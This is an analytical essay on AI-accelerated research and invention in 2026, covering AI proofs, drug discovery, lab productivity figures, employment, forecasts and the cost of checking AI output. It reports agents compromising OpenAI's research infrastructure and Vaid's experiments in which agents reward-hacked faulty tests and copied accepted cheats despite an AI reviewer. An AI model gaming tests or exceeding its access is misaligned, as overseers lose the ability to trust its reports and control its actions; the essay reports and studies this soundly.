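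The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound, into its frequencies. Computers have long used a method that takes about n log n steps for a signal of n numbers, or about 20 million for a million numbers. On 6 October OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that compute the transform and multiply whole numbers in very slightly fewer steps. Most experts had believed that n log n was the limit for multiplication.

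On 24 November OpenAI followed this with a full answer for the Fourier transform, in the standard simplified model of computation. Transforming n numbers takes about n times the square root of log n steps, and no method can do better. For a million numbers, the formula gives about 4.5 million steps, compared with 20 million for the old method. But the formula leaves out a constant multiplier, and if that is large, the old method will remain faster for any signal a real computer handles. Someone would still have to turn the theorem into a useful program, which is closer to what most people mean by an invention.

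The first Fourier results came out on the same day as a large batch of other proofs from OpenAI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta Magazine's count of 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. If that is right, people did little more than pick the question in most cases. In September, OpenAI's staff had steered the Navier–Stokes search for days. The steering that hard problems need may be falling quickly, or the October problems may have been easier.

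### A drug, from proposal to patients

A computer can check a proof within hours, but it can't check whether a catalyst works or a drug is safe. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of AI agents a research scope and told them to make progress. In five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, the agents produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs. In a sixth area, they proposed laboratory experiments, but the work stopped there because nobody had carried them out.

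The drug rentosertib has gone further. Insilico Medicine wanted a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its software identified the protein TNIK as a promising target and generated molecules that might block it. Chemists made dozens of candidates, and biologists tested them in cells and animals. Ren and colleagues report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (2024) that it took roughly 18 months to get from choosing the target to choosing the molecule. Healthy volunteers then took the drug to see whether it was safe.

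Doctors could give it to people with the disease only after that. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 71 patients in China. After 12 weeks, the amount of air that patients on the highest dose could force out of their lungs had risen by an average of 98 millilitres, while in the placebo group it had fallen by 20. Each of these groups had fewer than 20 people, so much of the difference could be due to chance. The trial was designed mainly to test safety, and a larger and longer one is needed to show that the drug works.

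Insilico's software is much older than the agents of 2026, so the case is a poor guide to how much of the planning a current system could do. Robots could also take over some of the chemistry. But the company would still have had to find clinics, doctors and 71 people willing to take the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Better AI would help most by proposing drugs that are less likely to fail in trials.

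### Counting attempts as well as successes

Estimating how often machines succeed at such steps requires a count of attempts, but the published counts are mostly of successes. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, used Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems to count how many famous ones were solved each year. From 2015 to 2025, about three were solved each year, none with any stated use of AI. In 2026, 13 were solved, all with AI, although three of those were not yet on the list.

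Most of these problems were famous long before anyone tried AI on them, so the companies can't have picked them afterwards to look good. The jump is also too large to be a fluke. But companies aim their best systems at famous problems because solving them brings publicity, so the count overstates what AI does for mathematics in general. The count also leaves out every famous problem that AI systems tried and failed to solve.

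In September, OpenAI tried all six open prize problems and announced a solution to one, Navier–Stokes. One in six is not a fair success rate, because staff took agents off the other five problems as soon as Navier–Stokes looked promising. The agents wrote roughly 300 billion tokens, about 170 billion of them on problems other than Navier–Stokes, including the successful work on Euler.

Complete records of failure are rarer. *Project Overview* (2026), an anonymous log written by an AI system, covers more than 200 attempts on the Riemann hypothesis in a single session with Claude, up to May 2026. Its own score for mathematical progress is 0 out of 10. Claude and Alpöge had a proof six months later, though someone who read the log at the time might reasonably have concluded that the problem was far beyond AI. Mowshowitz notes that forecasters on the website Metaculus were still predicting 2035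 just before the announcement. The log shows that access to a model and many attempts were not enough to produce a proof.

People fail too, and their failures are just as hard to count. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, a mathematician at Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had found problems in it. A fair comparison between people and machines would need to include all such drafts, most of which are never made public.

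In all the mathematical cases, people had posed the question long before a machine answered it. In Gusev and Bernal Neira's experiment, by contrast, the agents chose their own questions within a broad scope, which in some runs was a whole field. The two researchers found no major scientific error in the output they had checked, and judged much of it to be the kind of small advance that makes up most of a working scientist's output. They estimate that a full review would take them months, and until somebody does one, nobody knows how many of the agents' questions were new or worth asking.

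## Records and surveys: AI laboratories, workplaces and expert opinion

The companies that build AI keep records of ordinary work, including tasks that go badly, so their figures are less selective than reports of famous proofs. The records also cover the design of better AI, which is the kind of invention Good's argument depends on. But each company chooses what to count and what to publish, and has an interest in how the results look.

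### Two accounts from Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google's safety report for a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reported that the company's internal index of AI capability had kept rising at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

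Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that by September AI made 91.3% of the code changes at Google DeepMind, but people still steered or contributed to about 88% of changes. The other 11.9% counted as fully autonomous, which means that a person gave the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions.

The 88% is a poor measure of who had the ideas. A change counts as autonomous even when a researcher invented the method, explained it in one long message and accepted the resulting code. Telling the AI three times to fix a failing test makes a change count as steered, though the person has contributed almost no ideas. Across Google, AI generates 75% of new code, which developers then review, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The share was 25% in October 2024.

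On 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He used the term loosely to mean AI that helps researchers design, train and debug its successors. He did not claim that the process runs on its own (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026).

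This can be consistent with the October report. If ideas get harder to find, as in the growth models, a laboratory needs more and more research effort to keep up its pace, and AI may now supply much of the increase. AI would then be a major factor in progress even though progress was no faster than before. Google DeepMind also released four versions of Gemini 4 in about five weeks, but they were variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth, so the number of releases is weak evidence of faster research.

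The audiences also differed. A finding of rapid self-improvement in a safety report would raise doubts about releasing the model. Kavukcuoglu was speaking to the *Financial Times*, whose readers include investors and customers.

### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as one agent-workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. The organisation's median member, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay.

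Running time and spending measure effort, so when two agents do the same work, it counts twice. OpenAI also counted experiments, and in August the number per person running them was the highest since its records began in January 2025. But the company's compute had also grown significantly, so agents may explain only part of the increase.

OpenAI had another AI system judge whether the agents had succeeded at tasks whose outcome it could establish, and estimate how long those tasks would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

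OpenAI also sorted the agents' tokens by type of research work, and high-level planning made up a minimal share. That is weak evidence that people still do the planning, because planning would use few tokens even if agents did all of it. A decision to drop one project and start another takes a sentence, while the code that follows takes thousands of lines. The better evidence is the company's direct statement that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

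OpenAI announced a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and concluded from its own measurements that it had succeeded. It next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI has an obvious interest in finding that it met its own public goal, though the document reporting this result also includes embarrassing facts, such as that agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure in July.

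New security rules in August restricted work on the Astra models. Within a week, the chips allocated to Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2%, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. They evidently had other experiments waiting for chips, which supports the view that compute limits AI research even where agents are plentiful.

### Comparing researchers' next steps with Claude's

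Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower.

Others have been more critical. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks exactly what the question was and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) concluded that survey results in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about risk, because of the sample size and framing, and because people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

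Anthropic's most direct evidence about judgement comes from real sessions in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. The company picked 129 moments when the researcher had started on what turned out to be a detour. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared the model's proposed step with the researcher's. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

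Those were moments when the human choice had room for improvement. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. This at least shows that the judge did not automatically prefer the AI. If Mythos Preview's own figure was also 20%, it would beat researchers more than half the time overall only if their next move was already strong in fewer than about a third of all moments. Anthropic does not report that proportion, and many moments probably fall between the two kinds.

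The test suggests that Claude would be a useful second opinion when a researcher is going wrong, provided that somebody can tell when this is happening without knowing how the session ends. It doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers.

Claude has also run a whole project for which people supplied only the problem and the scoring rule. The problem was how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored each method by the share it closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, where Anthropic would have to use it.

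### How much faster AI research has become

More code and more experiments matter only if they lead to better models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether they do. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

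METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers well-specified tasks and draws on Anthropic's own index, which combines many benchmarks. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4 times.

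METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, Anthropic would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI, which made it about 1.7 times as fast again. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

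A new training method can also produce a burst of progress. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability and found it in three, beginning around the time companies introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. The fourth, in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools, showed none. Benchmark progress may therefore accelerate most on the kinds of task that companies train models to do.

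Anthropic's figures get smaller as they get closer to measuring the final result, from eight times the code, to four times the output by the staff's own estimate, to twice the rate of improvement. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because their baselines differ and the last baseline includes months when AI was already helping. Still, weak-link models predict this pattern when machines speed up some steps of research but not others.

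Anthropic's interests are hard to separate from these numbers. Scientific American points out that the company's essay on AI building itself, which called for the option of a pause, came days after it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that the METR assessment came out two weeks before the planned sale, and describes it as commissioned by Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment, only free use of Claude. More seriously, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement of material they can't see.

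AI companies can be tempted to understate how much AI speeds up their research, as well as to exaggerate it. In August, Anthropic stated publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both Google and Anthropic gave their cautious figures in documents about risk, where high ones would have been inconvenient.

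### From code to products

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar narrowing in software development generally. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

Work that AI doesn't speed up can explain the first gap. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work of releasing a program, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. Releases would then rise by about 30%. The remaining work includes deciding what to build, testing it and persuading others to approve it.

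Downloads also depend on how much software people want. A developer may release a third more programs that nobody needs, and the power company's agent could propose a thousand workable batteries for a town that needs one. More inventive activity therefore doesn't guarantee an equal increase in useful inventions. Downloads undercount some benefits, though, because a tool that a firm builds for itself may be valuable even if nobody downloads it.

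### What employment figures can and can't show

If firms needed less human problem-solving, employment in the jobs where AI is most useful should eventually fall. The 2026 studies find signs of this mainly among young people. In the United States, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but finds no discernible fall in total headcount.

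Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a more general cause, such as a weak labour market. The American and French comparisons between occupations make a purely general cause less likely in those countries, but exposed occupations also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI. For instance, technology firms hired unusually fast during the pandemic and had more hiring to reverse.

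Even perfect data of this kind could not settle what general AI would do. In Korinek and Suh's model, automation raises wages as long as enough tasks remain for people to move into, and wages collapse only when nearly all tasks are automated. The model therefore predicts healthy employment today whether machines will take over all tasks in 20 years or never. For example, a programmer whose coding is automated can still move to testing, but general AI could do both.

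Falling employment would also be ambiguous, since a firm may stop hiring beginners because it expects AI to replace them, even if the AI can't do so yet. Employment figures record what work firms pay for at current prices, so they are evidence of the economic worth of human work. They are much weaker evidence of what AI can do, and almost no evidence of whether firms still need their remaining staff to check results or make decisions.

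### Chess and Go after the machines won

Board games provide the longest record of people continuing an activity after machines surpassed them at it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, four games to one.

People kept playing chess after Kasparov's defeat, and 25 years later, in December 2022, Chess.com reached 100 million members. That figure counts accounts rather than active players, and many of them joined because of the pandemic and the television drama *The Queen's Gambit*. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people lose interest in a mental skill once machines are better at it. Some people do, including Lee, who explained when he retired in 2019 that even as the world's number one he would face "an entity that cannot be defeated". An Anthropic employee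 describes a similar feeling about research, saying that on days when everything works, "I can't help but think nothing I do matters".

Human play also improved. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021 in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*. They used a Go program to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the move the program would have chosen. The quality of play had changed little for decades but rose markedly after programs surpassed people. Players also made more moves that had not appeared in earlier recorded games, and these new moves became better over time.

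Some of that novelty probably came from the machines, because a move that a player learned from a program would count as new the first time it appeared in a professional game. The study is good evidence that people can learn from a stronger machine and that its arrival doesn't have to make them repeat old ideas, but we can't tell from it how many of the new ideas were human.

For a while, people working with chess programs also played better than the programs alone. In 2005, two amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament in which grandmasters could also use computers. The amateurs were better at deciding which program to consult and which positions to examine more deeply. As programs improved, such players had less to correct. In correspondence chess, which now allows computer help, nearly all games at the highest level end in draws.

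A machine can be far better than people on average and still make errors that an amateur can exploit. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat a leading Go program in 14 games out of 15 without using a computer during play. He slowly surrounded a group of the program's stones while drawing its moves elsewhere on the board, and the program didn't detect the danger. Researchers had discovered this weakness by training another program to look for one.

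Games are a poor guide to paid invention. People want to see humans play, but battery buyers have no similar preference for human inventors. A chess player's choices also remain valuable because the opponent is human. Players often prepare a move that the computer ranks second or third because the opponent is less likely to have studied it, whereas chemists have no opponent to surprise. Finally, a game has a set goal and a final score, while inventors have to decide what is worth making and may wait years to learn whether it works.

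Chess is a better guide to invention as a hobby than to invention that people need. People could keep designing batteries for pleasure, and learn a great deal from machines that design better ones, even if nobody needed the human designs.

### What AI researchers and economists expect

In late 2023, when the best public models could do only short programming tasks, the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. AI Impacts asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others the same question about every *occupation*, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance only by 2116.

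The 69-year gap makes little sense, because a machine that can do every task can do every job, so the date for all jobs should not be later than the date for all tasks. Both questions excluded work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and covered what would be feasible rather than what firms would adopt. Neither such work nor slow adoption can explain the gap, unless respondents disregarded the instructions.

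The gap may exist because respondents asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, including one they expected machines to take over last. Thinking of a surgeon or a researcher brings to mind all the small things the person does in a day, which the phrase "every task" does not. Whatever the reason, forecasts that differ by seven decades depending on the wording are a poor basis for planning. They also shift quickly, and a year earlier the corresponding dates had been 2060 and 2164.

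More recent forecasts from people inside the companies give much shorter timelines. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is nine months earlier. Clark has seen evidence that outsiders haven't, which is a reason to take his forecast seriously, but his company's value depends on such progress.

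*RSI Is the New AGI* collects more sceptical reactions from outside the companies. Arun Rao of the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks the journey will be longer than Anthropic expects. Matthew Barnett, co-founder of a company that works on automating jobs, points to shortages of data and compute.

Economists usually forecast AI's effect on output instead. Acemoglu's estimate and Jones and Tonetti's simulation of the historical pattern both give small gains. These are compatible with Clark's forecast, because an AI could train its own successor in 2028 while hospitals, building sites and power grids changed slowly.

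AI researchers and economists have been surprised before, and by late 2026 forecasts of intellectual feats seemed to err towards dates that were too late. Claude and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 came nine years before the date forecasters on Metaculus were predicting. This is a reason to distrust confident predictions that a particular intellectual task will take decades. It is weaker evidence about physical work, where machines have had no similar run of successes ahead of forecasts.

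### What the public wants

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In the AP-NORC poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of adults held this view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% thought development was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. It includes a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

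Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and those in Europe and North America more nervous.

These polls measure attitudes to AI and how fast it is developing, so they are only indirect evidence of whether people want to keep invention for themselves. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still want it to find a cure for a relative's illness, but may object to it deciding which illnesses to work on.

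## Whether people can still check what the AI produces

Even if machines did all the inventing, people might still have to check the inventions. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) reply to Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* that people will be missed, because someone has to verify that what the machines produce is correct and does what was wanted. They think the human time available for verification, rather than a shortage of intelligence, will limit growth.

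### The cost of doing a task and the cost of checking it

Their model gives every task two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as compute and recorded knowledge grow, and a firm automates once that cost drops below a human wage. The cost of checking the result is

c = w × t/S,

where w is the expert's wage, t is the time a mistake takes to show itself, and S is the expert's experience. Some programming errors show up in milliseconds, while a battery that catches fire in its third summer takes years. The model counts all of that time, even if the inspection takes an afternoon, because the expert remains answerable for the mistake until it appears. Experience makes checking cheaper because an expert can often foresee a failure without waiting for it. A firm pays for a check only if the cost is within its budget for that task.

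The two costs divide work into four zones, shown here with examples from the battery project.

| | People can afford to check the result | People can't afford to check the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap for a machine to do** | Safe industrial zone: calculating a cell's voltage | Runaway risk zone: predicting that a new cell will be safe for 15 years |
| **Expensive for a machine to do** | Human artisan zone: repairing a cell in a cramped cellar | Pure tacit zone: judging which chemistry the company will need in 20 years |

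More compute makes more tasks cheap enough to automate, but it doesn't by itself make them cheap enough to check. Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks worth automating minus the share people can afford to check, and they expect it to widen. They acknowledge that the gap can understate the danger. For example, if machines can cheaply do half of all tasks and people can afford to check only the other half, the gap is zero even though nobody checks anything the machines do.

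A firm may still profit from work in the runaway risk zone. Suppose checking a design costs $400, and one unchecked design in 100 causes $100,000 of damage. The expected damage is $1,000 a design, so society gains from a check that catches every fault. But a firm that bears only a fifth of the damage saves just $200 by checking, so it would rather skip the check. If the law made the firm bear half the damage, checking would save it $500, which is more than the check costs. Firms also have too little reason to check because some of the benefit, such as better testing tools, goes to their competitors.

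### Five experts and 10,000 designs

Suppose the power company has five experts who can each spend 150 hours a month checking designs, and each design takes two hours to check. Together they can check 375 designs a month. If the agents produce 10,000 a month, the experts can check under 4% of them, and if output doubles, that share halves. Checking all 10,000 would take 134 experts.

Experts may need to check only a small share of the designs. A company that wants one good battery can have its experts check the 375 most promising designs. This works only if the ranking is reliable. If the agents' own tests measure the wrong thing, the top-ranked designs may be the ones that score well because of that flaw.

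If the company wants to use all 10,000 designs, the experts can check a random sample. Suppose 1% of the designs are dangerous. A sample of 375 would contain about four of them, and would have a 98% chance of containing at least one. The experts would almost certainly learn there was a problem, but about 96 dangerous designs would remain among those they hadn't checked.

If they found no dangerous design in the sample of 375, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.8% of all the designs were dangerous. This would hold even if there were ten million designs. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to resort to sampling, but by emphasizing the shrinking share of output that people check, they make the problem look worse than it is. People can have grounds for trusting a system without spending more time checking it as its output grows.

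Whether those grounds are good enough depends on the stakes. If 0.8% of ten million batteries were dangerous, that would be 80,000 batteries. Experts checking a sample would also miss any fault they couldn't recognise in two hours, and their results would be poor evidence about designs from a later version of the AI.

### Whether checking has to stay human

In the model, checking remains human work partly by definition. Catalini and colleagues count a check as ordinary production work once a machine can measure the result, such as whether a program passes a test. Only checks that machines can't do still count as checking, so people do all of them, however few there are. The model also implies that their number shrinks, because experts' corrections to an AI's work become training data. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse". An expert who refuses to provide such data gains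 little, because a competitor can sell the same knowledge.

A general AI could do the intellectual part of checking too, so people might need only some reason to trust it.

In mathematics, machines can take over much of the checking. A proof in the Lean proof assistant consists of steps that each apply one of a small set of logical rules, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The check doesn't depend on how the proof was found, so an unreliable AI can write the proof without making the check less reliable. Finding a proof is usually much harder than checking it, just as finding the prime factors of a large number is harder than multiplying them together. The kernel could contain an error, so it helps to run several independent checking programs as well.

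People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. In Lean's counting numbers, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0, so a theorem that involves subtraction can mean something other than what it appears to. Lean will also accept a proof of any conclusion from contradictory assumptions. But reading a statement and its definitions takes far less time than reading 17 million lines of proof.

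Lean also can't check whether a result matters or whether it describes the world. An agent might prove from a set of equations that a battery never exceeds 60°C, and the proof would be valid even if the equations left out the effect of a broken fan. Catalini and colleagues count proofs among the results that are easy to verify. They contrast proofs with thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. Chemists could make it before biologists could verify its long-term effects. Most inventions have some parts that are easy to verify and some that are hard, and a proof assistant helps only with the parts that someone can state formally.

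### AI systems that check each other

For everything else, the cheapest checker may be another AI. Catalini and colleagues warn that relying on one creates false confidence, because systems trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 10% of its designs. A checker that catches 90% of those mistakes leaves 1% of designs faulty. A checker that shares most of the agent's blind spots and catches only 20% leaves 8% faulty, and adding a second checker of the same kind will hardly help.

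The argument is sound, but Catalini and colleagues assume the shared errors are large without measuring them. Human experts also share blind spots, since they read the same textbooks. A company needs to know which mistakes its AI checker misses and whether its human experts would have caught them.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that checking can also fail through reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, Vaid set programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. Agents could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but some violated their instructions by writing code just to pass the faulty test.

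When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Of the agents that saw a record in which a teammate's cheat was marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. There was little sign of a shared blind spot, although a deliberate cheat that breaks a stated rule is probably easier to spot than an honest mistake. Yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats then cheated too, even though the record marked nearly all of the cheats as rejected. One explanation Vaid offers is that the record showed agents a method that worked. As in the shadow evaluations, finding a fault didn't ensure that the agents did better work afterwards.

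Warnings reduced cheating in one experiment. A single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning from an honest agent, and only 2 after two warnings. However, once a cheat had been accepted into the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Cheating also became less common when new agents took over. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time. The rate was 32% for agents that started with an empty record and 39% for new agents that continued from written notes. A company could therefore delete rejected work from the shared record and start each task with new agents. It could also choose its model carefully, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often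 than a GPT model, so the ranking may depend on the setting. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

### What happened when output outgrew the reviewers

Some organisations already produce more than their people can review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. The average developer went from 21 proposed code changes a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. He, Agarwal and colleagues attribute at least a 1.5-fold increase, and possibly the full 2.09-fold increase, to AI.

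The number of changes at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became more superficial. The share of changes that reviewers commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while people still approved about half of all changes without commenting.

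Quality did not visibly suffer: the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the earlier human review had been unnecessary, or the AI reviewers made up for its loss. But developers reverse a change only when somebody notices a problem, and fewer people were now reading the code. He and colleagues note that these measures also miss security incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Catalini and colleagues' model predicts damage that stays hidden at first, so the figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but can't rule out a slow decline.

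Human review has also become less common in the public code of AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses 224 organisations and finds that people other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, the same share as in early 2024. For the contributors who automated most, the rate dropped below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% before they used agents, so part of the difference reflects who they are. Weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap between AI-written and other changes.

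The research archive arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, limited submissions instead. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 papers in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and that the September 2026 papers led to almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators. From 1 October 2026, each person could submit only two papers a month. Boboris calls the limit a "stopgap" while the archive improves its moderation. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). A limit per person affects only prolific authors, so it can't stop growth that comes from more people submitting.

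Avasthi (2026) objects that under the limit, human capacity determines how much science enters the record, regardless of how much science people are doing. The objection is fair, but the alternatives were to find more moderators, trust machines to moderate or let more papers through unread. Catalini and colleagues recommend a similar limit for firms. For example, if 5% of unchecked battery designs are dangerous and the power company will accept at most ten dangerous ones a month, it can release 200 unchecked designs each month in addition to the 375 that its experts have checked.

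The archive can also suspend authors for a year if a paper contains clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist (CERN Courier, 2026). Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the archive's computer science section, wrote on X that with such evidence "we can't trust anything in" the paper (404 Media). The rule saves moderators time, because an invented reference is much easier to spot than a mistaken argument. But it catches only careless authors, and an AI that never invents references could still get the argument wrong.

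### Where the next checkers would come from

People usually learn to check work by doing it first. Catalini and colleagues assume that experts gain experience through practice and lose a fixed share of it each year. If a chemist practises for 1,000 hours a year and loses 10% of her experience each year, her experience levels off at the equivalent of 10,000 hours. If AI takes over 80% of the practice, it levels off at 2,000, and each check costs five times as much at the same wage. She could make up the loss with 800 hours a year of simulated practice, but someone would have to pay for it.

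They call this loss of training the "missing junior loop". The fall in young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI is consistent with it, although employment figures don't measure what anyone has learned. In the model, more experience doesn't always make checking cheaper. If experts' pay rises faster than their experience, the most experienced ones cost more per check even though they work faster.

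In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library with or without an AI assistant, then gave them a quiz. According to Engineer's Codex, the AI group scored about four points lower on a 27-point scale and was not significantly faster. The largest difference was in debugging (finding and fixing errors), the skill a person most needs to check an AI's code.

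Practice with errors may explain the difference. PPC Land reports that participants without AI ran into three errors each on average, compared with one for those with AI. How people used the AI seems to have mattered too. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But the participants chose how to use it, so stronger learners may have been more likely to ask conceptual questions. The trial also covered only one library and one short session, so it can't show how much skill people lose over a career.

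Experienced people may lose skills as well. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI to help detect growths. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after. The study was not randomised, and a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. It also doesn't show that care got worse overall, because other patients had AI-assisted colonoscopies. But if the doctors did lose skill, they would be less able to notice what the AI misses.

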